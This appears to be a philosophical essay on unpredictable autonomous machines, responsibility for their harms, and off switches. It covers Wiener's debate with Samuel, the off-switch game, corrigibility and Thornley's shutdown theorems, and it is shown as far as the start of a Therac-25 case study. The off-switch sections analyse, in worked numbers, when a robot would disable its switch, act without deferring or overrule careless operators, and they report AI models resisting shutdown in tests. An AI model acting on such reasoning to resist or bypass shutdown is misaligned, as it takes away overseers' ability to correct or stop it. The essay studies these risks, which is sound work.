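# Unpredictable machines, responsibility for their harm, and the ability to switch them off

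## What it means for a machine to be morally unpredictable

An autonomous machine selects and carries out actions without a person approving each one. Automated insulin pumps, some missile batteries, self-driving cars and software agents that run their own commands all do this to some degree. The people who build and deploy these machines often cannot predict what they will do. Philosophers, engineers and lawyers have argued for decades about when this unpredictability matters morally, who should be held responsible for the harm it causes, and whether being able to switch a machine off makes up for it.

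Alaieri and Vellino, in *Ethical Decision Making in Robots*, divide what a robot does into five stages: it takes in information, analyses it, generates possible courses of action, selects one and performs it. A machine is autonomous in a modest sense if nobody has to step in between the selecting and the performing. Corti, a program that assesses emergency calls for signs of a heart attack, doesn't meet this definition because a human operator decides whether to send help, as the philosopher Fabio Fossa points out in his part of *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (2019), by Poulsen, Byford and colleagues. Some philosophers reserve the word "autonomous" for more than this. Wheeler, in *Autonomy*, asks what a machine would need in order to be self-governing, with goals it generated itself. But a machine can hurt someone unexpectedly without being self-governing in this sense.

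### Three kinds of ignorance

Epistemic unpredictability is not knowing which action a machine will take or what will follow from it. For example, a nurse may not know which corridor a robot that carries medicines around a hospital ward will take next. Moral unpredictability is not knowing whether what the machine does will be morally permissible. The nurse may not know, for instance, whether the robot will get round the ward without running a patient down. Philosophers use the term moral uncertainty for not knowing which actions are right, even with all the facts. If the robot reports every patient who keeps whisky in the bedside locker, the nurse can know that it does this and still wonder whether it should.

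Calling a machine's action impermissible means that the action does something to someone that nobody may do to them, not that the machine is to blame.

Writers on the subject have not settled on these terms. Lundgren (2021), in *Ethical machine decisions and the input-selection problem*, contrasts moral uncertainty with "factual uncertainty", which covers both the state of the world and the consequences of acting. The word "epistemic" can mislead, because *Towards a Framework Combining Machine Ethics and Machine Explainability* (2019) contrasts epistemic uncertainty, which comes from missing knowledge, with "aleatoric" uncertainty, which comes from chance. In that usage, the uncertainty about a robot that picks its corridor at random would be aleatoric. The standard classifications of machines do not help much either. A review of the field in *Artificial intelligence as a moral agent* found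 none that covers a machine's complexity, delegated autonomy and predictability together.

### Surprise without danger

AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go, beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016 with moves that nobody expected. According to Alaieri and Vellino, even its developers had difficulty working out why it made its brilliant moves or its mistakes. But the program could only play Go, and its unpredictability wronged nobody. Alejandro Rosas, another contributor to the paper by Poulsen and colleagues, concludes that AlphaGo needs no ethical capabilities of its own, however unpredictable it may be.

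Rosas says that unpredictability becomes morally risky once robots can work out the facts in any domain but still lack moral direction. That puts the threshold too high. An insulin pump has no grasp of the world at large, yet it can kill its wearer. AlphaGo was harmless because none of the actions it could take were dangerous, but another machine with a narrow competence may be able to do something lethal. Erica Neely points out in the same paper that restricting a machine to a safe domain worked for Go, but a machine built to cope with all sorts of situations has no such restriction.

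*The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom and Yudkowsky, 2014) discusses Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov. Its programmers could not have written down a good move for every position, because there are far too many positions. Even if they had, the machine would have played no better than they did, which was not well enough to beat Kasparov. So they gave up predicting its moves but kept a justified confidence that those moves would steer the game towards a win.

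Bostrom and Yudkowsky want something similar for machines outside games. They imagine an engineer who has no idea how his aeroplane will fly, perhaps by flapping its wings, but who promises that it is very safe. They doubt that any other kind of guarantee is possible for a general intelligence working on problems its makers never foresaw, even though such a promise sounds absurd. It is hard to tell a well-founded promise of this sort from wishful thinking.

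Chess is a favorable example, though, because every legal move is harmless. Deep Blue's programmers could therefore foresee the outcome and ignore the moves. The owner of a purchasing agent told to get the lowest price may correctly predict that it will succeed without knowing whether it will haggle or lie.

### Two machines

A machine can be much more unpredictable in one of these two senses than in the other. In an invented example, machine A plays one of 1,000 harmless tunes, each equally likely. Machine B kills a bystander one time in 100 and plays the same tune the rest of the time.

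Information theory has a measure of how unsure an observer should be about what comes next, the entropy. For outcomes with probabilities $p_i$ it is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

and the answer comes in bits, one bit being the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. For Machine A the sum is $\log_2 1000$, or about 10 bits. Sort its actions into permissible and impermissible, however, and they all land in one pile, which leaves no uncertainty about permissibility at all. For Machine B the two terms are 0.99 × 0.0145 and 0.01 × 6.64, and they add up to about 0.08 bits. It has one permissible action and one impermissible one, so the figure for permissibility is the same 0.08.

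| Machine | What it does | Uncertainty about the action | Uncertainty about permissibility | Expected deaths in 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Plays one of 1,000 tunes | about 10 bits | 0 bits | 0 |
| B | Plays one tune 99% of the time, kills 1% | about 0.08 bits | about 0.08 bits | 10 |
| C | Kills every time | 0 bits | 0 bits | 1,000 |
| D | Kills 99% of the time, plays one tune 1% | about 0.08 bits | about 0.08 bits | 990 |

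Machine B is far worse to deploy than Machine A, even though its actions are far easier to predict. Someone betting on the next action would win 99 times in 100 with Machine B and once in 1,000 with Machine A.

A machine is not safe just because an observer can predict what it will do or whether it will be wrong. An observer knows exactly what Machine C will do and knows that it will be wrong, so it is morally predictable, but nobody should release it. Machine D has the same entropy as B but kills 99 times as often. Entropy measures how unsure an observer is, but not how bad the bad outcome is or which outcome is the likely one, and anyone deciding whether to deploy a machine needs to know both.

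The example also makes the problem easier by assuming that somebody knows the probabilities. Testers who ran Machine B 100 times would have a 37 per cent chance (0.99 to the power of 100) of seeing it only play the tune. They would need about 300 runs to bring the chance of missing the problem below 5 per cent.

*On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) sets a much stricter standard, on which every output of a moral machine must entail a morally responsible action. Machine A meets this standard, but Machine B does not, and neither would a machine that killed once in a billion runs. Rice's theorem, a basic result in the theory of computation, limits how machines can be checked against such a standard. It shows that no algorithm can decide, for every possible program, whether what the program computes has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none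 do. The theorem rules out a universal checker, but an inspector could still check Machine A's thousand tunes one by one.

A decision can be unreasonable even when it causes no harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* illustrates this with a case from Frank Jackson. Jill, a physician, has a patient with a minor skin complaint. One drug will very probably relieve it without curing it. There are two other drugs, one of which will cure him completely and one of which will kill him, and she cannot tell which is which. She ought to prescribe the perfect cure judged by the facts, but the safe drug judged by her evidence, and we would blame her for gambling even if she got lucky. The entry assigns −100 to death, +100 to the cure and +90 to partial relief. With even odds, the gamble is worth 0 on average and the safe drug 90. Deploying Machine B is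 a similar gamble, and it remains unreasonable even if the machine plays 99 harmless tunes.

### Is it only ignorance of facts?

A sceptic can reply that moral unpredictability is nothing new, because it is only unpredictability about the facts combined with a moral standard for sorting them. Mathematics supports this if the standard is fixed and permissibility depends only on what the machine does, in what circumstances and with what results. Sorting those possibilities into permissible and impermissible can lose information but cannot add any, so uncertainty about permissibility can never be greater than uncertainty about the facts.

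The best test of this is a case where people dispute the standard. Fossa imagines a robot caregiver that feeds and hydrates a patient without ever hurting her. The patient is very weak but her judgement is sound, and she decides to stop eating. The robot keeps feeding her. A safety engineer would find no fault, and everyone present knows the robot will feed her at the next mealtime, yet they may disagree bitterly about whether it should. The sceptic's recipe gives no answer here because nobody can say which standard to use.

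The objection still stands. The robot itself is as predictable as a machine can be. The people in the room don't know the answer to a moral question, and they wouldn't know it if a human nurse held the spoon either. Their problem is moral uncertainty, and if we confused it with moral unpredictability, we would blame the machine's design for a disagreement among people. Rosas notes that in a real dilemma, where rights conflict, some party will call any decision unethical. He thinks designers should build such machines to comply with the law. That gives engineers a standard to work with, although the law may be wrong.

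So the sceptic is right about what moral unpredictability consists of. But Lundgren shows why engineers cannot settle the facts first and leave the ethics for afterwards. How fast a self-driving car ought to go depends on how reliably it can tell a pedestrian from a tree. Further measurement of the car cannot establish how reliable is enough, because that is a moral question about how much factual uncertainty people may impose on others. Lundgren adds a harder case, in which a machine applies a flawless moral theory but cannot detect some feature that determines the right action. The machine will then treat two situations as morally alike when they are not. Engineers could give it more inputs, but those bring risks of their own, to privacy for example, so someone has to decide how much certainty is worth those risks.

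### How much predictability to ask for

Alaieri and Vellino argue that people can trust an autonomous robot only if they know which ethical principles it applies and know that it applies them deterministically and predictably. They cite as a warning Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from messages Twitter users sent it. Users soon coaxed it into making racist and sexist remarks that its programmers had not predicted. Alaieri and Vellino think explicit rules are more promising than learned behaviour because a robot that follows rules can give reasons people will understand. They admit that rules can conflict, as when keeping a promised secret requires deceiving someone.

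Their demand combines determinism, predictability and moral acceptability, which are separate properties. A deterministic program always gives the same output for the same input, but its makers may have to run it to find out what that output is. Machine C is both deterministic and predictable, yet its behavior is appalling.

Brophy (2025), in *Black Box Deployed*, rejects strict predictability as a standard for large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. He considers it technically unrealistic because these models produce text by a probabilistic process, and undesirable because hard moral cases call for flexible judgement. He instead proposes "broad predictability", which lets a model's outputs vary as long as they consistently fit widely accepted moral principles. He calls this consistent fit moral concordance.

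Brophy's criterion comes close to requiring moral predictability without epistemic predictability, which is the right priority. Machine A would meet it but would fail Alaieri and Vellino's. The difficulty is in showing that a machine fits accepted principles "consistently". Brophy illustrates his criteria with a few hypothetical scenarios about a driverless public bus and ChatGPT-4o's answers to them. Machine B fits accepted principles 99 per cent of the time, and a handful of good answers could not reveal its failure rate of one in a hundred. Brophy concedes that current tools cannot give rigorous guarantees. His criterion also fails where people disagree about what is moral, as in the case of the patient who refuses food.

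Arvan, in *Mental Time-Travel, Semantic Flexibility, and A.I. Ethics*, thinks that existing approaches to programming ethical machines face a trilemma, in which the machine interprets its ethical requirements too strictly, too flexibly or too unpredictably. Alaieri and Vellino seem to accept the risk of excessive strictness, and Brophy seems to accept the other two. An engineer can avoid choosing among these risks if a machine has a short list of possible outputs, by fixing the rules and checking the whole list, but nobody has such a list for a language model that can write and run almost anything.

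### When ignorance excuses

Unpredictability matters to responsibility because ignorance is sometimes an excuse. *The Moral Responsibility Gap and the Increasing Autonomy of Systems* (Porter, Habli and colleagues, 2018) starts from a view that goes back to Aristotle, that people deserve blame only for what they do without compulsion and without ignorance. The control condition requires that a person was able to influence the outcome, and the knowledge condition requires that they knew of the risk or should have known. The knowledge condition includes what a person should have known because someone who takes too little care to find out whether an action will do harm is negligent, and negligence can deserve blame.

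Autonomous machines make both conditions harder to meet. Engineers decide what a system can do when they release it, but a system that keeps learning may change afterwards, and the engineers may be unable to explain how it gets from an input to an output. Two copies of one design can come to behave differently as they learn from different surroundings, so approving the design no longer guarantees that every copy is acceptable.

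Still, the knowledge condition concerns a risk, and a person can know of a risk without knowing which action will come next. A manufacturer who knows that Machine B kills once in 100 runs is not excused by being unable to say which run it will be. A second manufacturer runs it 20 times, hears a tune every time (the probability of this is about 82 per cent) and ships it without knowing of the risk, which he should have known about. A third tests for years by the best methods available and misses a fatal circumstance that had never arisen before. She has a real excuse, and if everyone else involved has one too, the death is a case of what philosophers call a responsibility gap, a harm for which someone should answer although no person meets the conditions for blame.

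Control is just as easy to overstate. A supervisor with an off switch seems able to have influenced the outcome, provided she could use it in time and stopping the machine would not itself have hurt anyone. She must also be willing to use it. Bostrom and Yudkowsky point out that an official who will be personally blamed if an override goes wrong has a career reason to let the machine's decision stand and blame the machine.

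### Blame, payment and prevention

"Responsible" has several meanings, and arguments about machines often shift between them. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023) treats responsibility as a relation between an actor and an occurrence that can hold in four ways. *What's my role?* (2024) follows the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart in listing role, causal, legal and moral responsibility. A machine can cause a death, but sources disagree about whether it can deserve blame. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* rules this out, while Alaieri and Vellino allow it for robots that learn from experience and make choices that humans did not deterministically program. Under their proposal, the less a machine's makers can predict it, the more responsibility moves from them to the machine. This gives makers a reason to build machines they do not understand, a problem that Alaieri and Vellino partly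 recognise.

Suppose a hotel buys Machine B for its lobby and the machine kills a guest. Blame concerns past actions, and a person deserves it only if both the control condition and the knowledge condition are met. A manufacturer's employee who hid bad test results deserves blame, but the hotel manager doesn't, because she had every reason to think she was buying a music player.

A duty to compensate also concerns past harm, but it can fall on people who did nothing wrong. As Porter and colleagues note, civil law sometimes imposes liability without fault, which lawyers call strict liability. A court might therefore make a company pay the guest's family without finding that anyone there was careless. The duty can even fall on someone who did not cause the harm, as when an employer pays for harm an employee caused.

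A duty to prevent harm concerns the future and comes with a role. *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* (2023) gives the examples of a captain, who is responsible for everything that happens on the ship, and a parent, who is responsible for how a child behaves. Whoever manages the hotel's machines has a duty of this kind towards the guests. The duty applies even if nobody has been found to blame, and it becomes stronger as the manager learns more. Before the death, she could honestly say that she had no idea of the danger, but she can no longer say so if she leaves a second Machine B running in the bar the next morning.

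## The argument over switching machines off, from Wiener to the off-switch game

Once the hotel manager knows what Machine B does, she can unplug it. People have offered this reassurance about machines since the early days of the electronic computer. Turing (1951), in *Can digital computers think?*, a talk on the BBC's Third Programme, mentioned in passing that turning off the power was a way to keep machines subservient. In the same talk, according to The Aperiodical's *I've re-recorded Alan Turing's "Can Computers Think?" radio broadcasts* (2018), Turing expected programming to become more like teaching. This makes a switch more important, because a teacher does not decide in advance everything a pupil will do.

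An off switch is any way for a person to halt, disable or withdraw a machine in use. It could be a plug, a recall notice or a command that cancels a program's passwords.

### Wiener's article and Samuel's reply

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he attacked what he took to be the ordinary person's view, that a machine can produce only what people have put into it, so they can step in and change its course whenever they like.

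Wiener's counterexample was a program that played checkers (draughts). The simplest game-playing machine scores each possible move, using fixed weights for such things as pieces won and freedom to move, and plays the move with the highest score. A learning machine also reviews past games and changes the weights to fit the games that were won. Wiener reported that such a program could beat its programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play and instruction. The programmer had written the procedure for changing the weights, but he had not chosen the final weights and might not foresee the program's tactics at all.

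Wiener allowed that people may be able to understand any machine they build "sooner or later". But he worried that a fast machine can finish its task long before anyone understands how it works, and by then criticism is useless. He compared the supervisor of such a machine to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles and motor nerves may be sound but who cannot stand up because he cannot sense what position his body is in. A supervisor can likewise have a working switch but no information about when to use it.

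Speed is only part of the problem. Wiener also imagined a bottle factory that runs on a program for maximum productivity. The unsold bottles may bankrupt the owner before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. He has months to switch the factory off, but the number he asked the machine to maximise keeps going up, so if he watches only that number he will think all is well. I find this case more worrying than the fast machine, because slowing the factory down would not fix it.

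Arthur Samuel, the IBM computer scientist who wrote the checkers program, replied in *Science* that September. In the extract reproduced in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he denies that a machine has a will. He argues that its apparent intentions are its programmer's, or "subsidiary intentions" that follow from them by rules the programmer specified. Apart from the occasional malfunction, he says, a machine produces only what people have put into it.

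Samuel may well be right about where a machine's intentions come from, but this does not answer Wiener. A person can accept the axioms of geometry without foreseeing all the theorems. The owner of the bottle factory supplied every instruction, and those instructions led to his ruin. Machine B kills people even though it has no will either.

Samuel's argument is stronger as one about responsibility. If the intentions are the programmer's, she cannot pass the blame to the machine. Wiener shared this concern, and in *God and Golem, Inc.* he describes "gadget worshipers", who admire machines partly because they want to avoid personal responsibility for a dangerous decision. They can leave the decision to a device that they do not fully understand and that seems objective.

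In the second edition of *Cybernetics*, Wiener says he has heard "again and again" that learning machines bring no new dangers because we can turn them off when we feel like it. He replies that to turn them off effectively, we must know "whether the danger point has come". Having built the machine does not guarantee that we will know this, and its speed makes the signs of danger harder to perceive and think through.

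Two decades later, Samuel (1981) was still unpersuaded. In *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, he called Wiener's later preoccupation with the dangers of automation "almost paranoid" and his fears "largely unjustified". He pointed out that Wiener had been much calmer in 1952, partly because Wiener believed that computers would always be severely limited. Samuel added that Wiener could not have foreseen how fast and complex they would become. But if Wiener was calm because he expected computers to stay limited, he had good reason to worry when they did not. The lack of a disaster by 1981 is also weak evidence about machines with more freedom to act than computers had then.

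### Five conditions for a useful stop

Wiener never drew up a list, but his examples suggest five conditions that have to hold if stopping a machine is to prevent harm:

1. Someone notices the danger.
2. There is still time to act.
3. The command reaches the machine.
4. The machine is safe once it has stopped.
5. The machine complies.

The bottle factory fails because nobody notices the problem in time. OpenAI had the same difficulty in 2026, when it could stop its agents but learned late what they were doing. Automatic safeguards help only in part. In *God and Golem*, Wiener discusses "failsafe" devices, which make a breakdown take a harmless form, such as a pump emptying itself instead of exploding. He thinks they are useful against a danger that engineers already understand but of very little value against one they have not recognised. For example, a sensor that cuts the power to an overheating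 motor will not stop one that runs in the wrong direction without overheating.

Time runs out when the steps between danger and halt take longer than the harm does. Stopping works only if

$$t_{\text{notice}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{send}} + t_{\text{halt}} < t_{\text{harm}}$$

where each term on the left is the time that one step takes and the term on the right is the time from the start of the danger to the harm. Wiener gives the example of a driver whose car may hit a wall before he can react to what he sees. Suppose that the car is doing 30 metres a second and he needs a second and a half to get his foot on the brake. The car covers 45 metres in that time. If the brakes then take off 7 metres a second every second, it needs another 64 metres to stop, so a wall 100 metres away is already too close. Faster reactions would help this driver, but no human reaction is fast enough for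 a machine that does its damage in a thousandth of a second.

Wiener used Goethe's poem about the sorcerer's apprentice to illustrate a command that never takes effect. The boy enchants a broom to fetch water and then cannot remember the words that stop it. He breaks the broom in two, but both halves go on fetching water. An operator would have similar trouble if a program copied itself to a second computer before she unplugged the first.

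A safe state is a condition in which a stopped machine causes no serious harm. A music player has one, but an aeroplane in flight does not, and an automated insulin pump may not either, since its wearer depends on it. Wiener said he would hate to ride on the first trial of a self-steering car unless it had a handle he could use to take over if it was heading for a tree. He was right to ask for a handle, because a switch that cut off the steering would have left the car on course for the tree.

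Wiener compared intelligent machines with slaves. An owner wants a slave to be both intelligent and subservient, but Wiener thought complete intelligence and complete subservience were incompatible. He supposed that many clever Greek slaves had dominated their Roman masters. The comparison becomes relevant when a machine can represent its own shutdown and plan around it, which a lathe or a lift cannot do.

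The stop prevents harm only if all five conditions hold, so small weaknesses compound. If each condition holds 90 per cent of the time, given that the ones before it do, the stop prevents harm only 59 per cent of the time (0.9 to the power of 5). For the stop to prevent harm 90 per cent of the time, each condition would have to hold about 98 per cent of the time.

### What stopping costs

Even a switch that prevents most harms can do more damage than it prevents, because people also stop machines that were doing nothing wrong. Suppose people use a machine 10,000 times and, without a switch, 1 per cent of the uses cause harm, or 100 in all. With a switch, supervisors prevent 90 of these harms but also stop 198 of the 9,900 harmless uses, a false alarm rate of 2 per cent. They stop the machine 288 times in total, and 10 harms still occur.

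Whether this is an improvement depends on how bad a stop is compared with a harm. If a stop is one-twentieth as bad, the 288 stops are equivalent to 14.4 harms and the total is 24.4, so the switch has removed three-quarters of the damage. If a stop is half as bad as a harm, the stops alone are equivalent to 144 harms and the total is 154, so people would be better off without the switch.

The break-even point has a simple form. If supervisors make $T$ stops that prevent a harm and $F$ that do not, and each stop costs $c$, the switch is worth having when

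$$c < \frac{T}{T+F}$$

The right-hand side is the share of stops that prevented a harm. In the example it is 90 out of 288, or about 0.31. So supervisors can accept many false alarms if stopping has almost no downside, but not if stopping is itself dangerous.

This creates a problem for machines that are already fairly safe. Suppose engineers improve the machine so that it causes harm in 0.1 per cent of uses, but its supervisors are no better or worse at telling danger from safety. The supervisors now catch 9 harms out of 10 and halt about 200 harmless uses.

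| Machine | Harms not prevented | Stops | Total if a stop costs 0.05 | Total if a stop costs 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% harmful, no switch | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1% harmful, with switch | 10 | 288 | 24.4 | 154 |
| 0.1% harmful, no switch | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.1% harmful, with switch | 1 | about 209 | about 11.4 | about 105.4 |

On the improved machine, using the switch does slightly more harm than good even when each stop causes little loss. The supervisors could require stronger evidence before stopping the machine, but they would then miss more real dangers. The arithmetic also gives every harm equal weight. If one of the ten harms could be a catastrophe, a supervisor should accept many more false alarms to prevent it.

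### Is prediction impossible in principle?

Engineers would depend much less on noticing danger in time if they could predict everything a machine would do. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues that such prediction is impossible for machines more intelligent than we are. He reasons that a person who could predict every decision of such a machine could make the same decisions herself. She would then be as intelligent as the machine, which contradicts the assumption that it is more intelligent.

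The argument has a gap, because she might predict the decisions without being any cleverer, by running a copy of the program on the same inputs beforehand. A bigger limitation is that the argument is only about predicting every single decision. An amateur who cannot predict a grandmaster's moves can still be certain that his bishop will stay on squares of one colour. Predictions like this are often enough for moral purposes, as they are for the nurse and the medicine robot.

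Another argument starts from the halting problem. Turing proved in the 1930s that no program can determine, for every possible program, whether it will eventually halt or run for ever. Suppose such a program, H, existed. A programmer could use it to write another program, D, which takes the text of any program and runs H to check whether that program halts when given its own text as input. D then does the opposite, running for ever if H outputs "halts" and halting if H outputs "runs for ever". When D is given its own text, it does the opposite of whatever H outputs about it, so H is wrong about D and cannot work for every program.

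A perfect detector of harmful programs cannot exist, because it would also solve the halting problem. Suppose someone adds a final instruction to a harmless program, and that instruction opens the floodgates of a dam. The new program does harm if and only if the old one halts, so detecting the harm would also determine whether the old program halts. Rice's theorem generalises this kind of result and rules out a universal checker of moral machines.

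Moor (1979), in *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?*, did not see the halting problem as a limit on computers in particular, because it seems to apply to humans as well. He thought computers would probably be better than people at judging whether a complicated program halts. He considered a machine's competence at a given task an empirical question. A long record of success is enough to show competence when the right answers are clear, as in betting on horses, but the reasons a machine can give for its decisions matter more when experts disagree. He cited MYCIN, a program that recommended drugs for bacterial infections and could explain its recommendations. In a preliminary evaluation, experts found 75 per cent of them acceptable.

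Moor is right that people can have good evidence about a machine without a general theory of machines. But a machine with a good record can still have a rare fatal failure, as with Machine B, so proofs are worth having as well. The impossibility results don't rule out proofs about many particular programs, such as one that counts to ten and exits. An engineer can also use a checker that returns "safe", "unsafe" or "don't know", and release only the machines it labels safe. Such a checker need never be wrong, but it will reject some machines that would have done no harm.

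In practice the obstacle is more often size. Strictly speaking, the halting theorem does not apply to a computer with a fixed memory, because it has only finitely many states and must eventually halt or repeat itself. But there can still be far too many states to examine. Moor quotes Samuel's estimate that exploring checkers completely would involve about 10<sup>40</sup> choices of move and take 10<sup>21</sup> centuries at three choices every billionth of a second.

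These results also do not make it impossible to stop a machine. A timer can cut the power to any program after an hour, even if no one can tell whether the program would have halted by itself. But a timer does not show whether an hour is too long, so Wiener's question about the danger point remains. His argument depends only on the possibility that people might understand the machine too late, which could happen even if prediction were possible in principle.

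### The off-switch game

Some recent AI models have resisted shutdown in tests, so designers cannot assume compliance. A machine can resist without a survival instinct. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) repeats a slogan that explains why: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". If a robot chooses whatever makes coffee most likely to arrive, and somebody might switch it off on the way, disabling the switch raises the chance of delivery.

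Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), proposed a simple model of how a designer might avoid this. It has two players, a human and a robot. The robot aims to do what is good for the human but is uncertain what that is. The robot moves first. It can act without giving the human a chance to intervene, it can switch itself off, or it can defer, which means waiting while the human either lets it act or switches it off.

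To see how the choice works, suppose that an action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. The human knows which it is and the robot does not. Switching off is worth 0. If the robot simply acts, the average result is

$$0.6 \times 10 + 0.4 \times (-20) = -2$$

so it would do better to switch itself off. If it defers to a human who never makes mistakes, she allows the good action and blocks the bad one:

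$$0.6 \times 10 + 0.4 \times 0 = 6$$

Deferring to the human is the robot's best choice by a wide margin. The robot does not disable the switch because the human's decision to use it would be evidence that the action was bad.

Real people make mistakes. Say that the human makes the wrong decision with probability $e$, whichever kind of action it is. She then allows a good action with probability $1-e$ and a bad one with probability $e$, so deferring is worth

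$$0.6 \times 10 \times (1-e) + 0.4 \times (-20) \times e = 6 - 14e$$

This stays above 0 as long as she is wrong less than about 43 per cent of the time. The robot should defer even to a rather poor judge, because it is so unsure itself.

The robot's gain from deferring to an infallible human shrinks to zero as it approaches certainty about the action's value. If it is certain that the action is worth +10, acting and deferring both give 10. If it is certain that the action is worth −20, switching itself off and deferring both give 0. The human can't tell it anything useful in either case, and if she sometimes makes mistakes, it loses by deferring. The table keeps these two values and varies only how likely the robot thinks it is that the action is good.

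| Robot's probability that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring | Robot defers if the human's error rate is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −2 | 6 − 14e | about 43% |
| 0.8 | 4 | 8 − 12e | about 33% |
| 0.95 | 8.5 | 9.5 − 10.5e | about 9.5% |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 − 10.1e | about 2% |
| 1 | 10 | 10 − 10e | never |

Confidence is harmless if it is justified. But if the true probability is 0.6, the robot believes it is 0.99, and the human is wrong 5 per cent of the time, the robot calculates that acting is worth 9.7 and deferring about 9.4, so it acts. In fact acting is worth −2 and deferring 5.3, so the robot has bypassed the switch in just the sort of situation for which people wanted one.

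The model also assumes that the human knows about the action in advance, has time to consider it and has a switch that works, which are the first three of the five conditions. The fourth is obscured because Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assign 0 to switching off and measure everything else against it. If stopping a machine would kill a patient, an action that only injured her would get a positive number. The game is about compliance, and in it a machine will comply if it is suitably uncertain about what people want and rates their judgement highly enough.

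### Objections to the game

Later work has mostly tried to make the human more realistic. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) represents human irrationality by giving the human a random utility function, so she may act on preferences other than her real ones. It also points out that the game covers any situation in which a machine can leave a decision to a person. A purchasing agent that asks for approval before it pays is one example. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) objects that this version is artificial and that the robot in it does not learn what the human prefers. It instead models the problem as a signalling game, in which one player's message gives the other information it lacks, and allows for humans with limited rationality.

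The more serious difficulty is that the human may not know enough. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* models a case where each player sees only part of the situation. A rational machine can always defer to a human who is fully informed and perfectly rational, but a fully informed machine never needs to defer. Suppose a software agent plans to delete a folder that it knows is backed up. Its operator can see the request but not the backup, so she would sensibly refuse. If deleting the folder is worth +10, the agent gets 0 by asking her and 10 by going ahead. The agent therefore does better by not asking, even though she has made no mistake and they share the same goal.

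However, she cannot tell this agent from one that has mistaken some other folder for a backup until the files are gone. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* argues that the natural remedies, giving her more information or letting the agent tell her more, do not always make the agent more willing to defer.

Neth, in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (2025), raises two objections to the claim that uncertainty about our preferences makes a machine defer. One is that an AI agent might not value learning. The game assumes a robot that ranks its choices by their average result, so it never expects to lose by getting free information. In the original example, with a human who is wrong 1 per cent of the time, deferring is worth 5.86 on average but could still end in −20. A robot that ranked choices by their worst possible result would therefore switch itself off rather than ask. That is safe enough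 in this case, but it shows that uncertainty leads a robot to defer only if the robot handles it in a particular way.

Neth's other objection is that a value-learning agent might not learn our actual preferences. An operator who approves everything at the end of a long shift reveals little about what she wants. If the robot thinks that an action is good with probability 0.8 and that its operator is wrong 35 per cent of the time, deferring is worth 3.8 and acting is worth 4, so it acts. A machine that models human error accurately therefore has a reason to overrule careless people. Its designer could instead make it believe that people are infallible, but more learning might correct that false belief.

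I think the second objection does more damage, since it applies even to a machine that reasons exactly as the game assumes.

 

### Corrigibility and the shutdown theorems

An alternative is to aim for compliance directly, whatever the machine believes about human judgement. Researchers call an AI system corrigible if it allows people to modify it or turn it off to prevent harmful behavior, a definition that *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* takes from Nate Soares and colleagues. Their 2015 paper on corrigibility adds that such a system must not deceive or manipulate its programmers, should repair its safety measures or at least report when they break, and must ensure that any new systems it builds can also be shut down.

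*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* mentions two simpler designs. Engineers could build a machine that cannot learn that shutdown is possible, so that it never resists, though this seems hard to sustain if the machine can read about itself. They could also build one that prefers to be off, which would probably limit the damage it could do.

A numerical example shows the problem with that preference. Suppose a machine values finishing its task at 10 and being shut down at 0. It then has a reason to block the switch. If its designers raise the value of shutdown to 12, it has a reason to get itself switched off, perhaps by alarming its operator. If they set the value at exactly 10, it has no reason to do either. Soares and colleagues studied this last approach, called utility indifference, and found it inadequate because a machine that values both outcomes equally also has no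 reason to keep the switch working. None of the proposals they examined met all of their requirements.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley has since proved theorems which suggest that the problem is general. They show that agents meeting some seemingly harmless conditions will often try to cause or prevent the pressing of a shutdown button, even when they must give something up to do so. One important condition is that the agent's preferences are complete, meaning that for any two outcomes it either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them. A small change can end exact indifference. If shutdown and carrying on are both worth 10 to the agent, and a new task raises the value of carrying on to 10.1, the agent now has a reason to prevent its shutdown. Patient agents, which care more about the distant future, will give up more now to influence the button.

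Thornley proposes giving up completeness by training agents to have no preference between a shorter and a longer run before shutdown, even if either run is made slightly better. Such an agent could still care about doing its work well while it was running. The theorems concern idealised agents, and it is unclear whether today's AI systems have preferences orderly enough for the theorems to apply. But a developer who rewards a system only for finished tasks may be training it to prefer a longer run, since it gets no reward if its operator stops it halfway through a task.

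## Therac-25: a machine that stopped after the dose was given

The Therac-25 was a radiotherapy machine controlled by a small computer. Its operators could switch it off, and it halted by itself when it detected a fault. Even so, it gave massive overdoses to six known patients in the United States and Canada between June 1985 and January 1987, and three of them died as a result.

Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a state-owned company, made the Therac-25 and installed eleven. In *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, Leveson and Turner (1993) pieced together their account from lawsuits, letters and regulators' files. Leveson writes in *Medical Devices* that nobody officially investigated the accidents, so only partial information exists about how AECL developed and checked the software.

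The Therac-25 was only modestly autonomous. An operator started every treatment with a keystroke, but the computer set up the beam. She approved what she saw on the screen, which did not always match what the machine was about to do.

### Two beams and one turntable

The Therac-25 treated shallow tissue with electrons and deeper tissue with X-rays. For electron treatment, magnets spread the beam over the treatment area. For X-ray treatment, the electron beam struck a target, which gave off X-rays, and a cone-shaped filter evened them out. The filter absorbed so much radiation that X-ray treatment needed about 100 times the beam current of electron treatment, according to *Turntable Positioning*, a sidebar to the investigation.

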